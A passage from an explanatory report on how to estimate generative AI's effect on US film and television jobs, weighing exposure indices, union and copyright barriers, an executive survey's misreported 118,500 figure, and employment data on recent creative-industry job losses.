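Leaving out cinema ushers, projectionists, counter workers and cashiers raises the industry's exposure to 46.0 percent on Arnon's index but lowers it to 0.20 on Microsoft's. The people who make films are therefore more exposed than the people who show them on Arnon's index, but less exposed on Microsoft's.

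Weighted by wages instead of jobs, film's exposure is about 45.6 percent, which is roughly comparable to Arnon's 40 percent for all US work. If job losses were proportional to exposure, the national loss of 1.4 percent would become 1.6 percent in film, or about 8,800 of its 554,000 jobs. That is only about 1,000 more than the 7,800 given by the national rate, so the mix of occupations explains very little of the gap between the national figure and the executives' 118,500.

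A staffing pattern also goes out of date. With Arnon's scores, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' table for May 2022 gives an industry exposure of 42.2 percent, 1.5 points higher than the table for a year later. Exposure fell because the mix of jobs changed, not because AI became less capable. The count of arts and media jobs fell by about 34,000, while the count of ushers and ticket takers rose by about 10,000. Someone who saw only the two percentages might conclude that film work had become safer.

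The mix has kept changing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* gives 39,270 producers and directors for 2025. That is 23 percent fewer than in the 2023 table, even though the newer count also covers sound recording.

### What a group average hides

The arts and media group behind Arnon's 45.8 percent includes coaches and umpires, who are almost absent from film. The 2022 table for the industry shows only about 110 athletes, coaches and umpires combined. Producers and directors hold 31 percent of film's arts and media jobs, so a fair average for film depends heavily on how exposed they are. If their true score were 30 percent instead of 45.8, the whole industry's exposure would fall by two points.

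The single figure also hides the wide variation that Microsoft's scores show within the group. Arnon provides a data file with scores for 784 occupations, and an estimate for film should use scores at that level of detail.

More detailed scores would still be mostly about text. Adding image generation to an index is possible in principle, and Felten, Raj and Seamans' method has a place for it. The ability scores in their index are weighted sums of how closely each of ten AI applications relates to the ability:

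exposure of an ability = weight of application 1 × its relatedness + weight of application 2 × its relatedness + …

The original version of the measure gave all ten applications a weight of 1. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) kept the weight of language modelling at 1 and set the other nine to 0. A researcher could do the same for image generation, which is also on the list, but not for video or voice generation, because the list doesn't include them.

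Basing the scores on image generation probably would not help much. The language-only scores have a correlation of 0.979 with the original ones, so dropping nine of the ten applications hardly changed how occupations compare. The method may mainly separate mental work from physical work, whichever kind of AI it starts from. If so, image-generation scores might still put budget analysts, who are near the top of the original list, above animators.

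Estimators can instead set the scores of the visual occupations by hand to see how the industry's exposure changes. Suppose video and voice generation raised actors, film editors, animators and camera operators from 45.8 to 80 percent on Arnon's index. The industry's exposure would rise from 40.7 to only 45.2 percent, because these four occupations hold just 13 percent of its jobs. An industry average can therefore barely move when the outlook for several occupations changes substantially, which is a good reason to publish the results by occupation.

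### Artists without a code, workers without a payroll

Concept artists draw what a film's characters and settings might look like before anyone builds or animates them, and storyboard artists sketch its scenes shot by shot. Image generators can produce this kind of picture, but neither job has its own occupation code. The federal table divides film's visual artists into art directors; craft artists; fine artists and illustrators; special effects artists and animators; and 640 "all other" artists. A concept artist could be counted in any one of several groups, depending on how the employer describes the job.

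The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Special Effects Artists and Animators* mentions that some workers in that occupation use storyboards. If 1,000 of the 12,280 people in the occupation were concept or storyboard artists, and half of them lost their jobs to AI, the occupation would shrink by 4 percent. That is less than the survey's standard error of 6.3 percent, so the official count might not clearly show the loss.

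Exposure scores have the same problem. An animator who builds and moves 3D models gets the same score as someone who paints ten versions of a spaceship for a director to choose from, even though their work is different. The table also has no separate line for voice actors or extras, although a studio may find a cloned voice or a generated crowd much easier to use than a generated lead actor.

Payroll counts also leave out most animators. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 63 percent of the 51,900 jobs in special effects and animation in 2025 belonged to self-employed people, and 10 percent, or about 5,200, were in the motion picture and video industries. Film employs about 27 percent of the animators who have an employer. If the same share of self-employed animators worked in film, they would add another 8,800. Nobody knows whether they do, but the payroll figure could easily be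 less than half of the true one.

It is also well below the 12,280 animators in the 2023 payroll table. The two figures come from different statistical programmes, so the difference isn't a reliable measure of decline, but it shows how much an estimate for one creative occupation can depend on which table is used.

Even a complete count of people would miss part of the loss, because film workers usually move from one project to the next. If AI shortens post-production, an assistant editor may work 150 days a year instead of 200, or earn four screen credits instead of six, but an annual count of workers would still include her. In the monthly data for film and sound recording, average weekly hours fell 7 percent, from 26.0 in August 2026 to 24.2 in September, while the number of jobs rose slightly. Part of the drop in hours may be seasonal, since the figure includes cinema staff.

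Hours are a better unit for this kind of work. FRED's *Hours Worked for Information* includes annual figures for the motion picture and video industries, covering both employees and unincorporated self-employed workers. A companion series counts jobs for the same groups, so an estimator can check whether hours are falling faster than jobs. Neither series separates cinemas from production or shows the cause of a fall. Both leave out freelancers who have incorporated themselves, as many better-paid film workers do.

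Unemployment figures can help, but they are erratic. Among people who last worked in film or sound recording, the rate jumped from 10.7 percent in September 2026 to 19.3 percent in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Payroll employment in those industries rose by about 3,000 that month. The end of several large projects could push up unemployment among freelancers who were never on a payroll. But the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate includes few film workers, so part of the jump may be chance.

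### Scenes that nobody shoots

Exposure scores are based on the idea that AI affects workers by doing some of their tasks, so they miss work lost when AI makes those tasks unnecessary. AI can't apply a false beard, and Microsoft gives the group that includes make-up artists a score of 0.06, one of the lowest in the economy. But if a director generates a battle scene instead of filming it, the make-up artist loses several days of work because there are no soldiers to make up.

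The same decision removes work for the extras, the camera operators, the electricians who power the lights and the drivers who bring the equipment. The loss does not appear in the task scores for these occupations, because it comes from a choice about the whole film. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges a related weakness in its exposure categories. The five measures behind them treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks, abilities or activities. They ignore how one part of the work depends on another, and in film that dependence also runs between occupations.

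An estimator can add the missing loss with a second factor:

work left = (1 − share of shooting days replaced) × (1 − share of the remaining work that AI does)

If generated scenes replace 10 percent of shooting days, and AI takes over 2 percent of a make-up artist's work on the remaining days, she keeps 0.90 × 0.98, or about 88 percent, of her work. Nearly all of her loss comes from the lost shooting days, which a standard exposure estimate leaves out.

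The effect could be large compared with the national figure. In May 2023, film had about 37,000 payroll jobs in ten occupations that work mainly on set or in support of it: actors, camera operators, lighting technicians, make-up artists, hairdressers, costume attendants, riggers, electricians, carpenters and truck drivers. If shooting days and the work in these occupations both fell by 10 percent, the loss would be equivalent to 3,700 jobs. Applying the national figure of 1.4 percent to the entire industry, including cinemas, gives 5,700.

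The 10 percent figure is invented. A real estimate would need evidence from budgets and shooting schedules, and would have to separate scenes that a production would otherwise have filmed from those it could never have afforded. A low-budget director who uses AI to generate a burning city probably hasn't cancelled a day of shooting, and she may create some work if an effects artist has to match the generated footage to the rest of the film. Studios have also been replacing extras and locations with computer graphics for decades, so some of the work AI takes over may come from effects artists rather than people on set.

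*The Art in Artificial Intelligence* (Vu and Laghaei, 2026) describes a similar loss in Canada's creative sector. By exposure alone, the sector is fairly ordinary, with about 61 percent of its workers in highly exposed occupations, compared with 56 percent of the whole workforce. But Vu and Laghaei argue that the main danger comes from people outside the creative professions who use AI to make things they would once have commissioned. They expect this mostly where mistakes do little harm and "good enough" is acceptable, and they think freelancers and beginners will suffer first.

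This fits some parts of film better than others. A producer who needs pictures for a pitch can generate them without hiring a concept artist, because the pictures won't appear on screen. Finished shots in an expensive film leave much less room for error. The evidence for the argument is still thin, as Vu and Laghaei mention only preliminary signs of a marginal fall in freelance contracts. They also define the creative sector broadly enough to include web developers and journalists, so their average for it should not be applied to film either.

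### Union contracts, the Oscars and copyright

National estimates that account for barriers to displacement use general ones, such as licensing laws and clients who prefer human workers. Film also has its own barriers, and each protects a different group of workers. An estimator should therefore apply them occupation by occupation instead of reducing the total by a single percentage.

Television writers have the strongest protection. The agreement that ended their 2023 strike set minimum numbers of writers, and Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, considers such minimums the most meaningful kind of safeguard against job loss. The agreement also excludes AI-generated text from literary material, so a studio can't use such text to take away a writer's credit.

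A minimum number of writers per show limits the estimated job loss. If a show employs eight writers and the minimum is six, AI can displace at most two of them, or a quarter, however exposed their tasks are. This limit applies only while the show exists, because the minimum doesn't require a studio to keep making the same number of shows. The 2023 agreement ran until May 2026, so an estimate for later years has to use the terms of its successor.

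Protecting writers barely changes an estimate for the whole industry, because they hold only 0.7 percent of its payroll jobs. Setting their exposure to zero would lower the industry's score on Arnon's index by 0.3 points. The protection matters far more in an estimate for writers alone, who come near the top of most exposure rankings.

For actors, an estimate depends heavily on how much, if anything, the final union contract makes studios pay to use synthetic performers, the union's term for generated actors. Before the 2026 negotiations, the chief negotiator of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, called for financial penalties large enough to cancel the savings from using them. The union reached a tentative deal with the studios in early May, but its details were not yet public when Hannan wrote later that month.

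Suppose an extra costs $250 a day in wages and another $150 in costume, make-up, meals and transport, while a generated one costs $20. A fee of $230 would cancel the saving on wages, but the studio would still save $150. A fee of $380 would remove the incentive completely. The fee might have to be higher for lead actors, because Hannan points out that a studio using a generated actor also avoids the risk of injuries, disputes on set and scandals. If the fee is high enough, an estimator can set the share of actors' work that is worth automating close to zero for productions under the contract, but productions outside it need a separate assumption.

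The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, now accepts only acting that humans have demonstrably performed. It can also ask film-makers how they used AI and how much of the work is human-authored. Hannan calls the rule a meaningful step but notes that studios don't submit every film for the awards, and that they could still generate extras and minor characters. An estimator could reasonably use the rule to lower the expected job losses for lead actors in prestige films, but not for extras, who are easier to replace and don't compete for Oscars.

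Copyright law gives studios another reason for caution. US copyright protects human authorship, so a studio may be unable to stop others from copying footage that a model generated with little human input. This should slow the use of AI for finished scenes and recognisable characters, which are what a studio sells. It matters much less for storyboards and concept art, because studios don't sell them and people usually redraw, build or film what they show. An estimate should therefore assume slower adoption for animators who produce final shots than for the artists who plan them. This difference should shrink if courts decide that editing and combining generated material is enough for copyright protection.

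Copyright does little to protect film and television workers' jobs. Hannan notes that intellectual property rights may stop AI companies from training on a production worker's designs, but don't stop a studio from replacing the worker. Many crew members also create nothing that these rights would cover.

Camera operators, make-up artists and the rest of the crew have the weakest barriers to displacement. Their union, IATSE, has established that work its members do with AI counts as union work, so it stays under the contract. That doesn't help if nobody needs the work. Hannan suggests that the union demand minimum staffing in its next negotiations, in 2027. Until it wins such terms, an estimator has little reason to lower an estimate of the crew's losses from scenes that are no longer shot. Even a minimum crew for each shooting day would not restore the work lost when days are cancelled.

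## Estimates made by asking entertainment executives

Some estimates come from asking entertainment executives how they expect AI to affect their staff, rather than from scoring tasks. The consulting firm CVL Economics did this for *Future Unscripted*, the source of the figure of 118,500 film, television and animation jobs. Between 17 November and 22 December 2023, it surveyed 96 chief executives and other top officers, 100 senior executives and 104 mid-level managers in six US entertainment industries. *Future Unscripted* concluded that generative AI would affect 203,800 payroll jobs by 2026, or 16.1 percent of the total. Four artists' groups commissioned the study: the Animation Guild (a union), the Concept Art Association, the Human Artistry Campaign and the National Cartoonists Society Foundation.

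### From 300 answers to 203,800 jobs

CVL Economics asked respondents how AI would affect their own business division over the next three years. The report's appendix lists three possible answers: AI tools would lead the division to consolidate job titles, they would replace job titles, or they would do neither. Respondents then estimated the percentage of jobs AI would consolidate or replace, and named the roles it would affect most. CVL Economics turned the answers into a "displacement score" for each industry, which it supplemented with data on employment, skills and job advertisements. The report gives no formula for the score.

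The simplest formula that fits this description is:

jobs affected = share of respondents who expect consolidation or replacement × average share of jobs they expect it to reach × payroll jobs

The estimate of 203,800 affected jobs is about one-sixth of the 1.27 million or so payroll jobs that the published percentages imply for the six industries. Almost two-thirds of respondents expected some consolidation or replacement. To produce that estimate, those respondents must have expected AI to affect, on average, about a quarter of the jobs in their divisions.

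The real calculation was probably more complicated. CVL Economics also describes the jobs as having "a sufficient number of tasks affected", which implies a cut-off like those in exposure studies, but it doesn't publish the cut-off. According to a footnote, the study adds executives' expectations to earlier research on task exposure. The 203,800 may therefore be partly an exposure estimate, and outsiders can't tell how large that part is.

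CVL Economics gives separate results for three industries:

| Industry | Responses | Payroll jobs, 2023 | Firms using or planning to use generative AI | Jobs affected by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, television and animation | 150 | 555,000 | 68.7% | 118,500 (21.4%) |
| Gaming | 60 | 390,500 | 86.7% | 52,400 (13.4%) |
| Music and sound recording | 60 | 21,300 | 53.3% | 1,800 (8.4%) |

These results are hard to explain without the formula. CVL Economics attributes the low figure for music to slower adoption, but gaming has the fastest adoption and its figure is still well below film's. Music executives also named vulnerable roles more often. About 55 percent of them expected AI to displace sound designers, compared with about a quarter of film executives. Perhaps music executives expected AI to affect only a few jobs in each role, but CVL Economics doesn't publish the percentages they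 gave.

The film estimate relies on only 150 answers, 30 of them from radio and television broadcasters. If two-thirds of the 150 expected consolidation or replacement, as in the whole survey, that share would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points even in a perfectly random sample. An error of that size would move the film estimate by about 13,000 jobs in either direction. Respondents also guessed the percentages of jobs affected, which adds further error.

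The employment base leaves out freelancers because it comes from employers' payroll records. CVL Economics reports that about 29 percent of work in arts, design, entertainment and media is self-employment or similar. If the same share applied to film, the industry would have about 227,000 more workers, and the same 21.4 percent rate would add about 49,000 to the total. CVL Economics expects freelancers to fare worse than employees. But a question about job titles can miss their lost work, since a freelance illustrator who loses half her commissions still has the same title.

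### How "disrupted" became "lost"

CVL Economics calls the same jobs "affected", "disrupted" and "displaced". All three words cover jobs that employers merge or turn into new roles as well as those they eliminate. If a studio merged two assistant sound editors' jobs into one and gave a 3D modeller a new title and duties, three jobs would count as disrupted, but only one person would be out of work. CVL Economics warns that 204,000 disrupted jobs need not mean 204,000 job losses, but only in the conclusion of its 56-page report.

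Some journalists kept the distinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Which entertainment jobs are most likely to be disrupted by AI* explained what counts as a disrupted job, and Cartoon Brew added that the total excludes freelancers. The Decoder's *GenAI could disrupt over 200,000 entertainment industry jobs by 2026, says study* also kept the distinction.

Others turned the estimate into a forecast of losses. C21Media's *Generative AI revolution could impact 200,000-plus jobs in US, survey suggests* reported that more than 200,000 jobs "will be lost or severely affected", which readers who miss the "or" will take as a count of lost jobs. A Film and TV Careers podcast episode, *204,000 Film Jobs Will Disappear by 2026* (2025), described disrupted jobs as disappearing and assigned the total for all six industries to film, where the estimate was 118,500. Moneywise's *'They'll continue to pay'* said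 that AI "could eliminate over 200,000 jobs by the end of 2026". The article names no source, but the number and date match those of CVL Economics.

The geography was also misreported. TVBEurope reported that AI could affect almost 204,000 film and television jobs in California, but CVL Economics put that number at 39,500, about a fifth as many.

Context's *Hollywood animation, VFX unions fight AI job cut threat* reported that 75 percent of industry bosses had eliminated, reduced or consolidated jobs after introducing AI. The survey used vaguer wording, asking whether AI tools had "supported" such changes in the respondent's division. The 75 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the survey's finding that only 25 percent of companies had a generative AI programme in place, while another 47 percent were planning one or just starting. Some respondents may have counted changes they were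 still planning, or informal use of chatbots by their staff. Others may have credited AI with cuts they would have made anyway.

A California State Assembly committee analysis from 2026, the last year of the forecast, still cites both the 203,800 figure and CVL Economics' estimate of 62,000 for California across all six industries. It keeps the word "disrupted", but it uses the figures to show what is at stake for creative workers and doesn't mention that the survey is older than most of the video tools they now face.

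### What the executives were in a position to know

Executives know things that task lists leave out, because they decide whether to buy a tool and whether to replace someone who leaves. Their answers therefore combine what AI can do with whether they intend to use it. CVL Economics also used the industry's job titles in its questions, such as compositor, re-recording mixer and storyboard artist. Some of these jobs have no occupation code of their own.

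The executives' answers may also reflect barriers that exposure scores miss. They expressed relatively little concern about writers and actors, although writers come near the top of most exposure rankings. Adam Fowler of CVL Economics told the Los Angeles Times he suspected the reason was the protections both groups had just won in their contracts.

The sample also looks reasonable in its use of AI. Of the companies surveyed, 25 percent had an AI programme in place, while the Census Bureau found in the same weeks that 26.1 percent of film and sound recording businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. The survey questions differed, and the Census figure covers fewer industries, but the gap would probably have been larger if the sample were mostly AI enthusiasts.

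A more serious problem is that the survey closed before OpenAI unveiled Sora, which makes realistic video from a written description, in early 2024. The programs that film respondents used most included ChatGPT and several image generators, but no dedicated video generator. CVL Economics asked which of 13 uses of AI would be effective within three years. The list included synthetic actors, dubbing and storyboards, but not the generation of whole shots or scenes. Executives who weren't thinking about generated scenes would have had little reason to predict losses among camera operators or make-up artists, which may have made their estimate too low.

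The state of the industry could have pushed their answers in the opposite direction. Strikes had stopped production for much of 2023, and companies in the United States were commissioning less new film and television than during the pandemic shutdown. An executive who already expects to run a smaller department may name AI as the reason, or plan to use AI because she can't afford to rehire.

The form of the question also pushes the estimate up. The three listed answers allow for consolidation, replacement or no change, but not for growth, so an executive who expected AI to add jobs could only pull the average towards zero. CVL Economics asked separately about new roles, and 94 percent of respondents expected AI to create some, but it left these out of the estimate because it considered them too uncertain to model. In the economy-wide survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives could also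 forecast growth, and the average answer was a fall of only 0.7 percent over three years. Some of the difference between 0.7 and 21.4 percent must come from the form of the question rather than from differences between film and the wider economy.

Percentages of respondents are also easy to mistake for percentages of jobs. About a third of film executives predicted that AI would displace sound editors by 2026. If each of them expected it to displace one sound editor in ten, and the rest expected it to displace none, the average forecast would be a loss of about 3 percent of sound editors' jobs. The average would be a third only if every executive who predicted displacement expected all sound editors to lose their jobs.

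A similar problem affects the industry total. Half the respondents worked for companies with at least 500 employees and 25 respondents worked for companies with fewer than 50 employees, but CVL Economics doesn't explain whether it gave more weight to those who answered for more jobs. Respondents also answered only for their own divisions. If the head of a visual effects department expects AI to affect half her team's jobs, her answer doesn't cover the company's accountants. If departments like hers were overrepresented in the survey, the estimate for the whole industry is too high.

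The Animation Guild had an interest in the result, because a large number helps a union argue for protection. Brandon Jarratt, a member of its executive board, told the Los Angeles Times that the union would use the study to plan its bargaining. Seven months later, AI was a central issue when contract talks opened, according to Variety's *‘Existential Threat’ of AI Central to Animation Guild Negotiations* (2024). But the answers came from managers, who had little reason to help the union. The sponsors' interest is therefore a better reason to be wary of the questions CVL Economics chose, and of words like "displaced", than to doubt the answers.

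### How to tell whether the forecast was right

The three years end in December 2026. The film forecast will be right only if generative AI has by then led employers to merge, replace or eliminate about 118,500 of the payroll jobs that existed in 2023. A count of the people working in film today can't show whether that has happened.

For example, suppose two studios each had 100 employees in 2023. At the first, AI affects 21 jobs, as forecast. The studio merges twelve of them into six, gives five people new roles, and eliminates four positions, which leaves it with ten fewer jobs. It then hires ten people to check and repair generated footage, so its total staff is unchanged even though the forecast was right. The second studio doesn't use AI, but it lays off 21 people when a streaming service cancels two series. Its staff shrinks by the predicted percentage, but the forecast was still wrong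 because AI didn't cause the layoffs.

Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, counts more than 200,000 jobs lost in US creative industries over the past four years. He considers AI's share extremely hard to prove, partly because media companies conceal their use of AI to avoid a public backlash and protect their copyrights. His total is almost exactly the number of jobs CVL Economics said AI would affect, but this is a coincidence, and his count begins about a year before CVL's survey. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, nevertheless attributes a loss of that size to AI. Axios (2026) lists other causes of the fall in film employment, including the end of the streaming boom, mergers and the move of production abroad.

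The most direct test would be for CVL Economics to ask the same 300 people what share of their divisions' late-2023 jobs they have since merged, replaced or eliminated because of AI. An average of around 21 percent among the film respondents, weighted by the number of jobs each was responsible for, would support the forecast, while an average of 5 percent would count heavily against it. However, executives may misremember or prefer not to admit these changes.

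Comparing roles could test the executives' judgement without a total count of jobs lost. About a third of film respondents expected AI to displace 3D modellers and sound editors, but only 15 percent expected it to displace storyboard artists, illustrators and animators. If they were right, employers should by now have cut or merged a larger share of sound editors' jobs than of storyboard artists' jobs because of AI. The ranking surprised the co-founders of the Concept Art Association, who had expected image generators to do the most damage. An anecdote in Moneywise gives some support to the co-founders' view. Two screenwriters said at a public event that they use AI to make pitch materials because hiring artists and a small crew would mean paying them before a project has financing. However, it isn't clear that the screenwriters would have hired anyone without AI.

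A California bill, SB 951, would require employers announcing layoffs to report how many were substantially due to AI, where the workers were, and which of their job functions AI would take over, according to a California Legislature analysis. Researchers could use these reports to test the part of the forecast about eliminated jobs. Like other layoff counts, the reports would not cover unfilled positions or lost commissions. They would also omit jobs that were merged if the people holding them stayed on.

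### A fifth of revenue and a fifth of spending

Two other forecasts for film and television also arrive at about a fifth, which makes it look as if three methods agree. But each percentage is a share of something different:

| | CVL Economics | PMP Strategy for CISAC | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 21.4% | 21% | About 20% |
| Share of | Payroll jobs | Audiovisual creators' revenue | Spending on original content |
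| What AI does to it | Leads employers to merge, replace or eliminate them | Puts it at risk | Influences it |
| By | 2026 | 2028 | About 2030 |
| Where | United States | Worldwide | Mainly United States |

CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, commissioned PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), which estimates how much creators will lose when AI output replaces human work. According to CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024), 21 percent of audiovisual creators' revenue and 24 percent of music creators' revenue is at risk by 2028. The Indian trade site TVNews4U reports a cumulative loss of €12 billion over five years for audiovisual creators. It writes that creators "will face" these losses, which presents a risk as a certainty, as also happened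 with CVL Economics' figures.

Lost revenue can't be converted into lost jobs without knowing how the loss is spread. A one-fifth fall in screenwriters' total income could mean that each earns a fifth less and none leaves the profession, or that a fifth of them lose all their work and the rest lose nothing. The figure covers authors, whose earnings depend on the use of their works, but not the much larger number of film workers paid by the day or week, such as electricians and camera operators.

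Even for authors, the 21 percent loss may not be measured against what they earn now. In the music half of the study, PMP Strategy measures the loss against a future without generative AI. If it does the same for audiovisual work, and revenue would otherwise have grown by 25 percent, a 21 percent loss would leave creators earning about 1 percent less than they do now. The estimate also depends on how much of the market AI output captures. For music, PMP Strategy expects around 60 percent of the revenue of music libraries, which license ready-made tracks, to go to AI output by 2028. CISAC writes that it commissioned the study "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies", and it wants lawmakers to act on the result.

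The consulting firm McKinsey interviewed more than 20 people, including studio executives, talent agents, academics and AI developers, and analysed industry data for its 2026 report *What AI could mean for film and TV production*. It expects AI to influence about 20 percent of spending on original content within five years, and estimates that AI could "address" about $10 billion of US spending in 2030. The report contains no estimate of jobs.

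AI can influence spending without reducing it. If an editor uses AI to sort her footage, her whole fee might count as influenced even though she does the same job for the same money. The executives McKinsey interviewed reported potential productivity gains of 5 to 10 percent in particular uses. If gains of that size applied to all $10 billion of influenced spending, which is a fifth of spending on original content, they would save $0.5 billion to $1 billion, or 1 to 2 percent of the total. Better tools could save far more by 2030, since the reported gains come from early trials, mostly in development and pre-production. But part of any saving would come from equipment, travel and locations instead of wages.

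The money saved might also stay in production. McKinsey expects distributors, such as streaming services, to receive most of it, and they could keep it as profit or commission more films. Computer-generated imagery ended up raising film budgets because studios used it to make more elaborate films. McKinsey has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on adopting AI, and it promotes that business in the report.

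McKinsey also projects that US spending on original content will fall by 2 percent a year, before any effect of AI, because buyers are turning to sports and licensed programmes. Spending would then fall by almost 10 percent over five years, several times the 1 to 2 percent that today's productivity gains would save. Film employment could therefore shrink considerably by 2030 even if AI displaced nobody.

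## What has happened to creative jobs, and how much is due to AI

Creative industries in the United States have been losing jobs for four years while most of the economy has grown. Politano counts more than 200,000 jobs lost by September 2026, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and sound recording lost more than 100,000, nearly a third of its jobs, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. He finds that the only other times media employment fell this steeply for this long were around the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

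The latest federal figures show no real recovery. Film and sound recording had 328,400 payroll jobs in October 2026, 3,800 more than in August but 2,000 fewer than in July, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Publishing, which includes software publishers in the federal count, shrank every month from June to October, falling from 893,400 jobs to 880,000 (BLS, *All Employees, Publishing Industries*). Broadcasters and other content providers had 336,900 jobs in June (Manfredi, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*, 2026) and lost another 5,000 in August (BLS, *The Employment Situation*, 2026).

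These monthly figures can change substantially after publication. In December 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* put November's employment at 392,000. By February 2026, after an annual revision, the Bureau gave 349,500 for the same month. The first figure is seasonally adjusted and the second isn't, which may explain some of the gap, but the figures for September and October came down by similar amounts. Comparing the original November figure with the one for October 2026 gives a loss of 63,600 jobs in eleven months, but much of that is probably due to the revision.

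The fall over four years is too large to be a statistical error, but its cause is disputed. *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study of California by the Los Angeles art school Otis College, concludes that AI is not responsible. Politano thinks the pattern of losses suggests that AI had some influence, though he says the exact amount is extremely difficult to prove.

### Film employment fell twice

The annual figures in the table help show when employment changed. The number of employees comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Full-time and part-time employees* and includes sound recording. The index, from FRED, covers only film and video but also counts the unincorporated self-employed. The last two columns are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly changes for film and sound recording.

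| Year | Employees | Jobs including self-employed (2017 = 100) | Output | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 367,000 | 89.4 | +14.0% | −14.9% |
| 2022 | 444,000 | 100.0 | +12.5% | +5.9% |
| 2023 | 381,000 | 92.1 | +3.7% | +21.0% |
| 2024 | 382,000 | 85.3 | −1.4% | +6.7% |
| 2025 | | 84.1 | | |

The first fall came in 2023, when writers went on strike in May and actors in July. Film and sound recording payrolls dropped from 426,900 in May to 390,000 in August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI is a poor explanation for this drop because, although chatbots could already write, the video generator Sora had not yet appeared and studios had little software that could produce usable footage.

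The 21 percent jump in output per hour that year is more likely due to the strikes than to automation. Companies could keep selling and showing finished films while production was stopped, so output held up as working hours fell sharply.

The jobs did not come back when the strikes ended. The number of employees was flat in 2024, and the index that includes the self-employed fell by another 7 percent, which suggests that freelancers did worse than staff.

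Payrolls then fell a second time, from an average of 382,000 in 2024 to 328,400 in October 2026, a drop of about 14 percent. That percentage is rough because the two numbers come from different series, but in the monthly series alone, October 2026 is 61,600 jobs below August 2023, which was in the middle of the strikes. AI is a more plausible cause of this fall than of the first, because video generators improved greatly in between, but the best statistical studies of creative employment use data that end in 2024.

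### Fewer shows, mergers and production abroad

The end of the streaming boom could explain much of both falls. According to Otis College, streaming platforms raced to commission new programmes during "Peak TV" and lost a lot of money because subscriptions didn't cover the cost. They then cut production budgets substantially, and companies have produced far less since. When a series is cancelled, its drivers and editors both lose work, however exposed their jobs are to AI.

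Politano also names mergers in Hollywood, production moving abroad, and audiences leaving for social media creators. Axios gives a similar list. Mergers would reduce American employment because two merged studios need only one legal department and may commission fewer films. Moving production abroad would shift American jobs to other countries, where a series still employs a full crew.

Production records could help separate these causes from AI. If companies are making fewer films, or making them elsewhere, American shooting days should fall while the hours worked on each film stay about the same. If AI is replacing people, each film should need fewer hours. In 2024, film and sound recording output fell by 1.4 percent and output per hour rose by 6.7 percent, so hours fell by nearly 8 percent. AI could explain these figures, but so could the industry earning more from old films and spending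 less on new ones.

### California's 114,000 lost jobs

California's creative employment fell from a peak of 848,000 in late 2022 to about 734,000 in 2025. Film, television and sound lost 29.6 percent of their jobs and traditional media lost 33.8 percent. These figures use Otis College's broad definition of the creative economy, which covers nine sectors, including fashion, architecture and technology ("new media").

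To find out why the jobs went, Otis College used shift-share analysis, which splits a change in local employment into three parts:

national effect = starting jobs × growth of all US jobs

industry effect = starting jobs × (US growth of the industry − growth of all US jobs)

regional effect = starting jobs × (local growth of the industry − US growth of the industry)

The three effects add up to the actual change because the growth of all US jobs and the growth of the industry nationally cancel out. For California, the regional effect was a loss of 57,000 jobs. If the state's creative sectors had kept pace with the same sectors nationally, they would have lost about 7 percent of their jobs instead of 13 percent.

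Otis College blames California's high costs for much of the regional loss. Prices there are about 11 percent above the national average, and housing costs are more than 50 percent higher. To check whether AI could be responsible instead, the college compared each sector's exposure to AI with how well California had done in that sector relative to the country. It found no meaningful relationship, and the least exposed sectors had done worst.

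Otis College's comparison tests whether AI hurt California more than other states. There was little reason to expect that, since 21 percent of California's businesses use AI, compared with 20 percent nationally. The comparison can't detect an effect that AI has everywhere, because it subtracts the national trend first. If AI eliminated 5 percent of creative jobs in every state, California would lose about 42,000, all of them counted in the industry effect and none in the regional one. The comparison would therefore show no effect even if AI had caused the entire national decline.

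The industry effect may also be larger than the other 57,000 lost jobs. If total US employment grew by 4 percent over the period (an assumed figure), the national effect would have added about 34,000 creative jobs in California, so the industry effect would have to be a loss of 91,000.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Otis College estimates that the largest California-specific losses were 4,500 jobs in creative goods, 4,500 among independent artists and their managers, 4,100 in fashion and 4,000 in new media. Even if each of the other five sectors had lost 4,000, the total would be 37,100, well short of 57,000.

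If the ranking is right despite this, few of California's film job losses had causes specific to the state. Judging by the sector's 19 percent share of creative employment, California lost between 48,000 and 59,000 film, television and sound jobs. Fewer than 4,000 of those losses would be specific to the state, and nearly all the rest would be part of the industry's national decline. Shift-share can't show how much of that decline is due to AI, cancelled series or production that has left the country.

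### Growth in the most exposed occupations

Otis College's other argument is stronger. The college used three separate indices to identify the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI, and found that their employment had grown faster than the rest of the economy since ChatGPT's release. Writers, artists and software developers all gained jobs. There were also consistently two to three times as many job advertisements for highly exposed occupations as for less exposed ones. The data show no mass displacement of writers, which should have been visible if it had happened.

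The result is much less informative about film. Software developers are in the exposed group, and growth in a large occupation can hide a fall in a small one, such as illustration. Two of the indices, by Eloundou and colleagues and by Felten and colleagues, miss most of what video generators can do. It is also unclear which workers the comparison covers. Otis College describes the chart as showing jobs in California, but in its methods section it describes the occupational data as national.

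Otis College contrasts these gains with losses among actors and dancers, whose work seems far less exposed. But actors also lose work when a director generates a scene with AI instead of filming it. Counts of actors are also erratic. The federal table for film and sound recording lists 19,410 in 2025, while the May 2023 table for film alone listed 15,530.

### What AI does in post-production

Otis College's consultants also interviewed more than 20 people in post-production, visual effects, animation, motion graphics and software between late 2025 and early 2026. They found AI most reliable at laborious tasks with an easily checked result:

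- rotoscoping, which means tracing a figure frame by frame to separate it from the background
- removing the wires that hold up a stunt performer
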